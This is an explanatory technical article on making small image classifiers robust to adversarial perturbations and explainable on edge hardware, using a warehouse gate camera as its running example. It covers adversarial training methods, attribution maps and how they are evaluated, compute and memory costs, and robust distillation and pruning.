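# Adversarial robustness and explainability of neural networks on edge devices with limited compute

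## Adversarial training, explanations and the limits of edge hardware

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to keep answering correctly when someone has slightly altered its input to mislead it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Explainability, in the narrow sense used here, means showing which parts of an input drove a particular answer. Researchers developed most methods for both on servers with large graphics processors (GPUs). Many networks run instead on edge devices, which are computers close to the sensor, such as microcontrollers, phones, gateways and small GPU boards, with far less memory, computing capacity and electrical power.

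Delay, bandwidth and privacy are still good reasons to compute at the edge. *Onboard Optimization and Learning* (Pavel, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts the delay of a cloud service at 200 to 300 milliseconds when the uplink is poor, and that of edge deployments at about a sixth of this. Road-safety signalling between vehicles needs an answer within 10 to 100 milliseconds. *BitTrain* (Hosny, Neseem and Reda, 2021) gives the example of traffic cameras at every crossing in a city, which would have to send gigabytes to the cloud each day.

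The running example is a small image classifier in a camera over a warehouse gate. It sorts colour pictures of 80 by 80 pixels into ten classes, including "person", "forklift" and "empty". The owner wants the network to recognise a person even if somebody has shifted each pixel by a few brightness levels. The owner also wants to know which part of the picture triggered an alarm. Everything has to run on the chip inside the camera.

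Engineers usually shrink a network to fit it on an edge device. Quantisation stores the network's numbers and computes with them in fewer bits, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Pruning removes weights, filters or whole channels, and distillation trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Pavel and colleagues collect results in which pruning whole filters or channels cut the arithmetic of ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, by 60 to 74 per cent and lowered accuracy by about one per cent. The pruned networks ran 1.8 to 2.9 times as fast on hardware that included an Nvidia Jetson board and a phone chip. These results cover accuracy on ordinary pictures, but not whether the smaller networks resist attack as well as the originals or whether their explanations are as good.

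### The devices, and where robust training can happen

A microcontroller is a single chip that holds a processor and its memory. It typically has a few hundred kilobytes of working memory and a megabyte or so of permanent storage for the weights, and it draws from a few milliwatts to a few hundred milliwatts. Phones and gateways (the boxes that connect a group of sensors to the internet) have gigabytes of memory and run on a few watts. An embedded GPU board, such as those in Nvidia's Jetson series, adds a graphics processor and draws from about 5 watts to several tens of watts. These are rough figures for common products, and some models fall outside them.

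The Jetson Nano, a small board in that series, has 4 gigabytes of memory, but Hosny and colleagues note that the main processor and the GPU share it. Different classes of device also work together. *A Survey on Trustworthy Edge Intelligence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes end devices, which sense and do a little processing, from edge nodes such as gateways, which have more storage and computing power and can take over some of the work. A gate camera with a microcontroller might therefore raise the alarm itself while a gateway in the same building computes the explanation.

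Robust training can take place on a server before the camera ships. The extra computation then happens only once, on hardware that can handle it, and the resulting network needs no more arithmetic per picture than an ordinary network of the same shape. But the server usually lacks pictures from the gate itself, with its odd angle, winter light and particular forklifts. Training on the device uses those pictures, which never have to leave the camera, but every attack step then uses the device's own memory and battery. Federated learning spreads the work across many cameras. Each one trains for a while on its own pictures and sends only the updated weights to a server, which averages them and sends the result back to all the cameras. Pavel and colleagues note that accuracy may drop when the devices hold differently distributed data, as cameras over different gates surely do.

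Training can be finished before the device ships, but explanations must be computed afterwards for every picture an operator asks about, so a powerful training server does not reduce that computation.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to make the loss $L$ small on average over the training pictures $x$ with their labels $y$. The loss is a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the right label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside this objective:

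$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change that the attacker adds to the picture, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. In the most common setting, $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget (a limit on the $\ell_\infty$ norm of $\delta$). The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training the network to reduce the loss under that change. The formula is attractive because no allowed attack could fool the network if the loss were small for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so the network's robustness depends in practice on how good the approximate search is.

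The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). For one picture it runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the picture.
2. Run the network forward and compute the loss, then run it backward to get the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Move each pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge. This is the projection.
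5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights on the final picture, with its correct label, as in ordinary training.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Suppose a pixel of the gate picture has the value 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, with $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$. The attack can set it anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and the slope stays positive, the first step moves it to 107. The second step moves it to 109, which the projection cuts to 108, and it stays at 108 after that. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$, which requires much less compute but makes the attack much weaker.

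The evidence that ten or so PGD steps from a random start are enough is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses lay close together, with no outliers. They conjecture that attacks using only gradients will not find much worse perturbations than PGD does, though they concede that isolated ones may exist. They also rely on Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for improving the weights. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for networks with the usual kinked activation functions, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their runs.

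On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, their widened ResNet reached 95.2 per cent accuracy after ordinary training. After training against seven PGD steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon = 8$, its clean accuracy, or accuracy on unchanged pictures, was 87.3 per cent. Its robust accuracy was 56.1 per cent against FGSM, 50.0 against seven PGD steps and 45.8 against twenty, so a robust accuracy figure is close to meaningless without a named attack and budget. The figure can also be inflated by gradient masking, where a network looks robust only because the attack could not get a usable gradient.

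In the same work, very small networks trained against PGD on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, learned nothing and gave the same answer for every image, although they learned the task well under ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, the team made the layers ten times wider, which multiplies the number of activations by roughly ten and the number of weights in most layers by a hundred. This is a problem for small devices because robustness seems to require capacity, which quantisation and pruning reduce.

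### Methods of explanation

Write $S_c(x)$ for the score that the network gives to class $c$. The simplest explanation, the vanilla gradient, is the slope of that score with respect to each pixel value:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

A saliency map shows this gradient as an image, usually after taking absolute values. Bright pixels are those where a tiny change would alter the score most. Computing the map is almost the same as step 2 of PGD, but uses the class score instead of the loss.

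Vanilla gradients have two well-known faults. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate one of them with a network of a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it has already levelled off at $x = 1$. The slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so the map gives no credit to the only input there is. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, often a black picture, to the actual picture:

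$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{x_i - x'_i}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

($F$ is the network's output and $\alpha$ here marks the position on the line, not the step size of PGD.) In the toy example the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average slope is 0.5 and the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change in output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the picture and the output at the baseline, so a user can check whether $m$ was large enough. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5 per cent, though a translation network took 100 to 1,000. With a black baseline the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so a black forklift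 could trigger the alarm at the gate but receive no attribution on the map.

The other fault is noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, showed that the slope at a single pixel can swing sharply between pictures that look identical to a person. They average the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the picture:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

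where $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ is random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Beyond 50 copies they saw little further change. Their judgement rested on looking at the maps, so it supports the claim that SmoothGrad maps are tidier and leaves open whether they are truer.

A class activation map (CAM) is built from the output of the last convolutional layer, a stack of small feature maps that each respond to some pattern in some region. CAM multiplies each feature map by a weight for the class in question, adds them up and stretches the sum to the size of the image. In the original version, the weights come from the final layer of the classifier, which must have a particular simple form. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, computes them from gradients propagated back only as far as the last convolutional layer. Both versions produce coarse maps. If the gate camera's last feature maps measure 10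 by 10, each cell covers a block of 8 by 8 pixels, which is enough to tell a person from a forklift beside them but not to single out a badge.

LIME and SHAP treat the network as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It makes many altered copies of the input (for pictures, usually by blanking out patches), records the network's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. Patches with large coefficients count as important. Because the copies are random, the result is partly random too, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this uncertainty is too large to ignore.

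SHAP scores each input feature by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the change in the model's output when the feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features. Lundberg and Lee, who proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), showed that these are the only scores in a broad class of additive explanations that meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Computing them exactly is NP-hard, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out, so users have to approximate them for any sizeable input. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists the main methods: a LIME-style weighted regression (KernelSHAP), random sampling of feature combinations, and shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

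### Judging an explanation

Explanations have no ground truth to be checked against. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and inputs 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference between the two methods somewhat subjective. Researchers therefore measure properties that a good explanation should have.

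Sparsity is how far a map concentrates on few inputs. The usual measure is the Gini index, familiar from income statistics. With the $d$ absolute scores sorted from smallest, $a_1$, to largest, $a_d$, it is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{a_k}{\sum_j a_j}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

The index is 0 when four pixels have equal scores and 0.75 when one of them holds the entire score. With thousands of pixels, the maximum approaches 1. A sparse map is easy to read, but it can highlight the wrong pixels.

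Faithfulness, often called fidelity, is how well the map identifies the inputs that the network relies on. The obvious test is to delete the highest-ranked pixels and measure how quickly accuracy falls, with a faster fall indicating a better map. But the shape of the deleted region can itself reveal the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on only the outlines of the deleted regions in CIFAR-10, without any pixel values. It still named the right class almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the full pictures. Earlier tests, which filled the holes with one fixed colour and then retrained the network on the damaged pictures, had therefore largely been measuring the shape of the holes.

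ROAD (Remove and Debias), the test that Rong and colleagues propose instead, fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, one sixth for each direct neighbour and one twelfth for each diagonal one, plus a little noise. When neighbours are missing too, it solves a system of linear equations for all the missing values at once. The filled-in pictures look natural enough that the network needs no retraining. On their hardware, judging one explanation method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for the older procedure with retraining. ROAD also gave more consistent rankings of eight explanation methods. With fixed-colour filling, the ranking from removing the most important pixels first was unrelated to the ranking from removing the least important first. With ROAD, the rank correlation between the two was 0.58, a decent but imperfect agreement.

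*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurring a finished map, or coarsening it by max-pooling, improves its ROAD score in most comparisons, although neither step uses any information about the network. Class activation maps are smooth and blocky by construction, so some caution seems right when one scores better than a pixel-level map on ROAD.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) counts it among the crucial requirements for explanation maps. A small disturbance that doesn't change the decision shouldn't change the map either, but an attack that flips the decision should change the map visibly, according to the paper. Input-side stability compares only the maps before and after the disturbance, while output-side stability divides the change in the map by the change in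 the network's outputs. The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between networks. If the same disturbance shifts two networks' maps by 10 per cent, but shifts one network's outputs by 10 per cent and the other's by 1 per cent, the networks tie on the input-side measure. On the output-side measure, the network with the steadier outputs looks ten times worse because its denominator is smaller, even though steady outputs are what adversarial training is meant to produce.

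Finally, attribution agreement is the similarity between the maps of a compressed network and those of its original. It is easy to compute but can be mistaken for faithfulness. For example, pruning may lead a gate network to rely on a person's legs where the original relied on the head. A faithful map of the pruned network should then differ from the original's map.

### The cost in passes

Counting passes through the network gives a rough estimate of the compute each of these methods needs. If one forward pass takes 1 unit of compute, backpropagating the gradient to the input takes about one more, and computing the gradients of the weights takes about another. An ordinary training step therefore takes about 3 units.

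A training step against ten-step PGD starts with ten rounds of attack, each with a forward pass and a backward pass to the input, for a total of 20 units. Updating the weights on the resulting adversarial image adds 3, so the whole step takes 23 units, about 7.7 times as many as an ordinary step. People usually quote a figure of 11, counting ten full forward-and-backward passes for the attack and one for the update. That figure is right if the software computes weight gradients during the attack and discards them, because each round then takes 3 units and the total is 33. Skipping these gradients is one of the few ways in this field to reduce computation without a drawback. When they are skipped, training with the seven attack steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 requires 5.7 times as much computation as ordinary training, and with their forty steps on MNIST, nearly 28 times.

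This section compares the running time of explanations with that of a plain inference. The times below assume that the gate camera takes 50 milliseconds to process one picture and that running time is proportional to the number of passes.

| Task | Cost in units | Time at 50 ms per unit | Gradient needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1 | 0.05 s | no |
| CAM in its original form | just over 1 | about 0.05 s | no |
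| Vanilla gradient | 2 | 0.1 s | yes |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 100 | 5 s | yes |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 100 | 5 s | yes |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 1,000 | 50 s | no |

KernelSHAP takes as much compute as LIME for the same number of samples. A Shapley estimate over individual pixel values would take far longer. The image has 19,200 values (80 × 80 pixels in three colours), and adding them one at a time in even one order takes 19,200 network calls, or 16 minutes at 50 milliseconds per call.

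Speeds on real devices will differ from those these counts imply. In the pruning results above, cutting arithmetic by 60 to 74 per cent would, on its own, have made a network 2.5 to 3.9 times as fast, but the reported gains were smaller. The gaps in the table are still large enough to remain despite considerable error. Integrated Gradients, at 5 seconds a frame, is too slow for live video, though it might be acceptable to an operator who reviews one alarm an hour. Even one backward pass can be too much for mobile or embedded hardware that barely keeps up with its video source, as Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland (2019) observe in *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI*, and the camera then starts to drop frames.

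### The cost in memory

An edge device can take longer over a computation, but its memory is fixed. Computing gradients takes a lot of memory because the program has to keep every intermediate value, or activation, until the backward pass has used it. In a network with two multiplications, for example, an input of 3 and a first weight of 2 give a hidden value of 6. ReLU leaves it unchanged, and multiplying it by the second weight, 5, gives an output of 30. During inference, the program can overwrite the 6 once it has computed the 30. Training also requires the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. For the second weight this is 6, the hidden value itself, and for the first it is 5 × 3 = 15, which requires the input.

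If the gate camera's network has ten layers, each of which outputs 19,200 numbers, as many as the picture contains, inference needs room for only one layer's input and output at a time. With 8-bit integers that is 38 kilobytes, which fits on a microcontroller. A backward pass needs the outputs of all ten layers, normally stored as 4-byte numbers, and the resulting 768 kilobytes per picture do not fit. A training batch of 128 pictures takes 98 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone or a Jetson board, but this example network is very small. Hosny and colleagues measured the training memory of well-known vision models and found that activations took up most of it and that it grew steeply with batch size. They concluded that a Jetson Nano could not train an average state-of-the-art model of the time. If memory runs out and the board has no disk space set aside for the overflow, the operating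 system kills the process.

PGD adds little to peak memory because each round of the attack frees its activations before the next begins. The only extra storage is for the perturbation, which takes 77 kilobytes per picture in the example, about a tenth of what the activations take. At equal batch size, adversarial training therefore needs about as much memory as ordinary training, but much more time and energy. A one-hour training run at 10 watts would take nearly eight hours at the same power.

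Checkpointing, a common way of saving memory, adds more computation when training includes an attack loop. It discards most activations and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them, which takes roughly one more forward pass each time. An ordinary step goes from 3 units of compute to 4, whereas a PGD-10 step goes from 23 to 34, because each of the ten attack rounds also needs the extra forward pass. Hosny and colleagues propose a method that avoids recomputation. Many activations are exactly zero after a ReLU, so the method stores only the non-zero values and a bitmap of their positions. This saved up to 34 per cent of training memory when half the activations were zero, without any loss of accuracy.

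On microcontrollers, the software rules out gradient-based methods even before memory becomes a limit. Networks there usually run on inference-only software such as TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers, which has routines for computing each layer's output but none for derivatives. It also plans its memory in advance so that each layer overwrites earlier results that are no longer needed. Quantisation adds a further difficulty because rounding to integers turns a smooth curve into a staircase whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps. With such software, the camera cannot run PGD or produce a vanilla gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. It can still run the original CAM, as well as LIME and its relatives, though these last methods are slow.

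The software is at least as much of a limit as the chip. A saliency map needs only the gradient with respect to the input. In the two-multiplication network that gradient is 5 × 2 = 10, and to compute it the program only has to store whether the ReLU let the value through. For the gate network, storing one bit per activation takes 24 kilobytes, and two working buffers for the gradient take another 154. In theory that fits into 256 kilobytes, if someone writes the derivative routines by hand.

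A device's inability to compute gradients does not protect it, because an attacker can compute them on another machine. Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD images made on a separately trained copy, without using the target's gradients. Accuracy fell from 87.3 to 64.2 per cent.

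## Cheaper robust training on a server: fewer attack steps, distillation and pruning

A manufacturer that trains on a server does the extra computation for robustness once, before any device ships, and the amount depends mainly on the number of attack steps. The usual test case is CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8 brightness levels, written as 8/255. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, timed this case on two Nvidia V100 server GPUs over 155 epochs, or passes through the training set. A ResNet-50 took 1.1 hours with ordinary training and 6.8 hours with ten-step PGD. A WideResNet-28-10, which has much broader layers, took 2.2 and 14.7 hours. Robust training therefore took 6.2 and 6.7 times as long, somewhat less than the factor of 7.7 predicted by counting passes through the network.

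Gupta and colleagues also shorten training without changing the attack. They train on clean images until the loss levels off and only then switch to PGD. Early in training the weights are far from their final values, so adversarial images made against them are of little use later. A finished robust network classified attack images from the first epochs almost as well as clean ones. In their runs, accuracy suffered unless the switch came before the first cut in the learning rate, which followed epoch 100. Switching after 100 ordinary epochs and running 55 adversarial ones would reduce the 14.7 hours to about 6.6. They report cutting training time by up to a factor of 2.5 with comparable or better accuracy.

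### Free training and one-step training

The backward pass that updates a network's weights already runs almost all the way to the pixels. Extending it by one layer gives the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, with almost no extra computation. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a training method that uses this.

1. Take a batch of pictures and add the current perturbation, which is zero at the very beginning.
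2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep the gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
3. Update the weights with the first gradient. With the sign of the second, move the perturbation by a full step of $\varepsilon$ and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on the same batch $m$ times in all, then carry the perturbation over to the next batch as its starting point.

Dividing the number of epochs by $m$ keeps the total computation the same as in ordinary training. With $m = 8$, each image goes through eight attack steps in a row, as in PGD, but the weights change after every step.

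On CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet, free training with eight replays took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD. Its clean accuracy was 86.0 per cent and its robust accuracy 46.3 per cent against twenty PGD steps with ten random restarts. The PGD-trained network reached 87.3 per cent clean accuracy and 45.5 per cent robust accuracy. Results depend heavily on the number of replays, $m$. With two replays, clean accuracy was 91.5 per cent but robust accuracy only 33.4, and with ten, clean accuracy fell to 83.9 without any gain in robustness. Gupta and colleagues object that finding a good value may take several runs, which reduces the time saved. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses free training for its robust models.

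*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) returned to FGSM, the one-step attack that most researchers had given up on for training, but started the step from a random point near the original image. The method shifts each pixel value by a random amount within the budget $\varepsilon$, computes the gradient at the shifted image, takes one step of size $1.25\varepsilon$ and clips the total perturbation to the budget. A second forward and backward pass then updates the weights.

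With $\varepsilon = 8$, the attack step is 10 levels. If a pixel's original value is 100 and the attack starts at 103, the step moves it to 113 and clipping reduces it to 108. If the attack starts at 94, the step moves it to 104, which is within the budget and needs no clipping. In the units of the previous section, the attack takes 2 and the update 3, so a training step takes about 1.7 times the computation of an ordinary one. Wong and colleagues count it as two ordinary steps.

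They combined this with two tricks from DAWNBench, a competition in fast training. One raises the learning rate steadily to a peak and then lowers it, which cuts the number of epochs needed. The other does much of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with a ResNet-18 on a single consumer graphics card. All the networks were trained with both tricks and tested against an attack with fifty PGD steps and ten restarts.

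| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8, random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Free training, eight replays | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

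Wong and colleagues trained a network to 45 per cent robust accuracy in six minutes, when PGD training had taken 80 hours. Most of the saving came from a faster training recipe and a smaller network, which together cut the time by a factor of more than 280. With both changes, seven-step PGD reached the same accuracy in 17.5 minutes, and going from seven steps to one cut the time by a further factor of 2.8.

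PGD also stayed 4.6 percentage points ahead in the longer runs. That gain seems worth an extra hour for someone training one network on a server. One-step training makes more sense for a team that has to retrain often or has only a small machine.

Because one-step attacks are weak, the robustness they produce in training could be an artefact of gradient masking. Wong and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a network small enough for exact verification, which proves for each picture whether any allowed change can fool the network. The network had convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a layer of 100 units. At a budget of 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, verification proved that no allowed change could fool the network on 96.8 per cent of the pictures after one-step training and 96.7 per cent after PGD training. This rules out masking for this small network and budget.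 Exact verification was too slow for a budget of 0.3 or for the CIFAR-10 networks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Two of the one-step runs in the table ended with a robust accuracy of zero. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Partway through a training run that seems to be going well, the network's resistance to multi-step attacks collapses, often within one epoch, with no warning sign in its accuracy on clean pictures.

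Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded such a collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1 to 0.0 per cent, while accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent. Testing only with FGSM, the training attack, would therefore have made the model look much more robust.

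Their explanation concerns the shape of the loss around a picture. If the slope is the same everywhere within the budget, one full step uphill finds the worst allowed change, so FGSM is as good as any attack. If the surface is curved, one step can jump over the peak. Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 1 at the original picture, 5 at a shift of 4 levels and 0.5 at a shift of 8. FGSM tries only the shift of 8 and finds a low loss, while PGD takes smaller steps and finds the 5. Training against FGSM rewards the network for lowering the loss at the one point FGSM tries, and the network can do this by bending the surface without becoming robust.

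Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure the bending by gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point $x+\eta$ within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

A value of 1 means the gradient points the same way everywhere, and a value near 0 means the directions are almost unrelated. In the collapsing ResNet, the value dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

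Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same collapse in a small network, with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained at 10/255. One filter had turned into an edge detector that greatly amplified fine noise, and its weights kept growing. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that, on this account, the random start helps mostly by making the perturbations smaller. Wong and colleagues had thought it helped by showing the network more varied perturbations. With a budget of 8 and a step of 10, the root-mean-square shift per pixel value is about 7.1 levels instead of 8, and the loss is closer to a straight line over a shorter distance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running FGSM with a step of 7 and no randomness. It reached 45.4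 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 45.6 for the random start and 36.4 for a full step of 8, all with training stopped before the collapse.

The random start therefore only postpones the problem. On CIFAR-10 it raised the largest budget at which one-step training works from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. The standard budget of 8/255 leaves little margin. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed, but at larger budgets than plain FGSM. A precaution that takes little compute is to run PGD on one small batch at intervals and stop training when accuracy plunges. With this check, plain FGSM kept 38.9 per cent robust accuracy in the runs of Wong and colleagues, but clean accuracy was only 71.1 per cent because training had ended so early.

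Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose GradAlign, which adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255. Minimising the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM. In the timings of Wong and colleagues, an epoch of seven-step PGD took only 4.1 times as long as a one-step epoch, so GradAlign loses most of the time saved by using a single step.

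Later work has looked for a remedy that avoids this extra computation. Some methods add stronger noise, some penalise curvature more efficiently, and others adjust the step size during training. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the step size. The paper reports that in a collapsed network trained at 8/255, accuracy under FGSM fell sharply with a step of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255, so the smaller change fooled the network more easily. It calls this epsilon overfitting and attributes it to training with a fixed attack size, which lets the network adapt to a few predictable points.

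This seems to contradict Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who had concluded that variety is not crucial because PGD training worked equally well when they pushed every pixel value to the edge of the budget (50.6 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 50.5). But that experiment kept all ten attack steps. A multi-step attack searches repeatedly for points where the loss is high, so the network has to resist more than one of them. Varying the step may well matter only when there is a single step, in which case both findings can be correct.

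SORA needs two gradients, both of which one-step training already computes. One comes from the attack, taken at the random starting point, and the other from the weight update, taken at the attacked picture. Comparing them shows how much the slope along the attack direction has changed over the step. If $v$ is a running average of the new slope divided by the old one, the largest step for the next batch is

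$$\alpha^* = \min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\; \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\Big)$$

where $\alpha_0$ is a base step size and $\alpha_{\max}$ a ceiling. The fraction is an estimate of where the loss peaks. If the slope has dropped to 0.8 of its old value over 2 levels, then at the same rate it will reach zero after $2/(1-0.8) = 10$ levels, and a longer step would overshoot. When the surface is nearly straight, $v$ is close to 1 and the ceiling applies. The method then draws a random step between 0 and $\alpha^*$ for each pixel value, which supplies the variety.

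The cosine between the two gradients can also give early warning of the collapse. In a CIFAR-10 run with FGSM, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies against FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevents the collapse with one fixed group of settings and matches or exceeds the robustness of earlier one-step methods. The fixed settings may be the more useful result, since tuning a method for every dataset uses up the compute it was meant to save. So far, these comparisons come only from SORA's developers.

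### Making the robust network smaller

None of this makes the finished network any smaller. Distillation does, but the ordinary version compares the small network (the student) with the large one (the teacher) on clean pictures only, and nothing in it asks the student to resist an attack. Micah Goldblum and colleagues changed this in 2020 with adversarially robust distillation, which shows the student an attacked picture and the teacher the clean one:

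$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, S_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,S_\theta^{\tau}(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

$S_\theta$ is the student and $T$ the teacher. CE, the cross-entropy, is the ordinary loss on the true label. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The temperature $\tau$ softens both models' probabilities so that the less likely classes count too, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. PGD finds the perturbation $\delta$ by attacking the student. If the teacher gives a clean picture 80 per cent "cat" and 15 per cent "dog", the student should give the attacked picture nearly the same probabilities.

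Goldblum and colleagues made MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, more robust this way than with adversarial training alone. Each training step takes about as much compute as a PGD training step for the student plus one forward pass of the teacher. However, a robust teacher has to be trained first.

Pruning usually removes the weights with the smallest values, but a small weight can still matter under attack. Suppose that deleting a weight of 0.1 raises the loss on attacked pictures from 1.0 to 1.6, while deleting a weight of 0.5 raises it only to 1.2. Pruning by size removes the wrong one. HYDRA, which Vikash Sehwag and colleagues published in 2020, learns what to remove from the robust objective itself. It looks for a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, one entry per weight, that keeps at most $k$ weights:

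$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^N}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta \odot m,\; x+\delta,\; y)\Big] \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i m_i \le k$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplying each weight by its mask entry. Gradient descent cannot directly optimize a mask of zeros and ones, so HYDRA gives every weight a continuous importance score. In each forward pass it keeps the $k$ weights with the highest scores, and it adjusts the scores by gradient descent while the weights stay frozen. It then fixes the mask and retrains the remaining weights against attacks.

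Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, review this and about fifteen related studies. HYDRA, tested on networks including VGG-16 and a fairly narrow WideResNet, improved on an earlier method in compression, accuracy and robustness at once, but its pruned networks still fell short of the unpruned ones. Researchers now use HYDRA and robust distillation mainly as baselines for newer methods.

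In the reviewed experiments, two groups found that pruning a large robust network gives a more robust network than adversarially training one of the same final size from scratch. Training a large network on the server can therefore be worthwhile even when the deployed network will be small. In another, unpublished experiment, robustness began to fall at milder compression than clean accuracy did, so a developer who checks only clean accuracy may prune too far. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that the studies most favourable to pruning as a standalone defence did not test against PGD.

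The kind of pruning also affects robustness. In one of the comparisons, removing individual weights preserved robustness best and removing whole filters preserved it worst. But ordinary chips, including simple edge processors, gain speed mainly from removing whole filters, because they still compute with scattered zeros unless the software or hardware can skip them.

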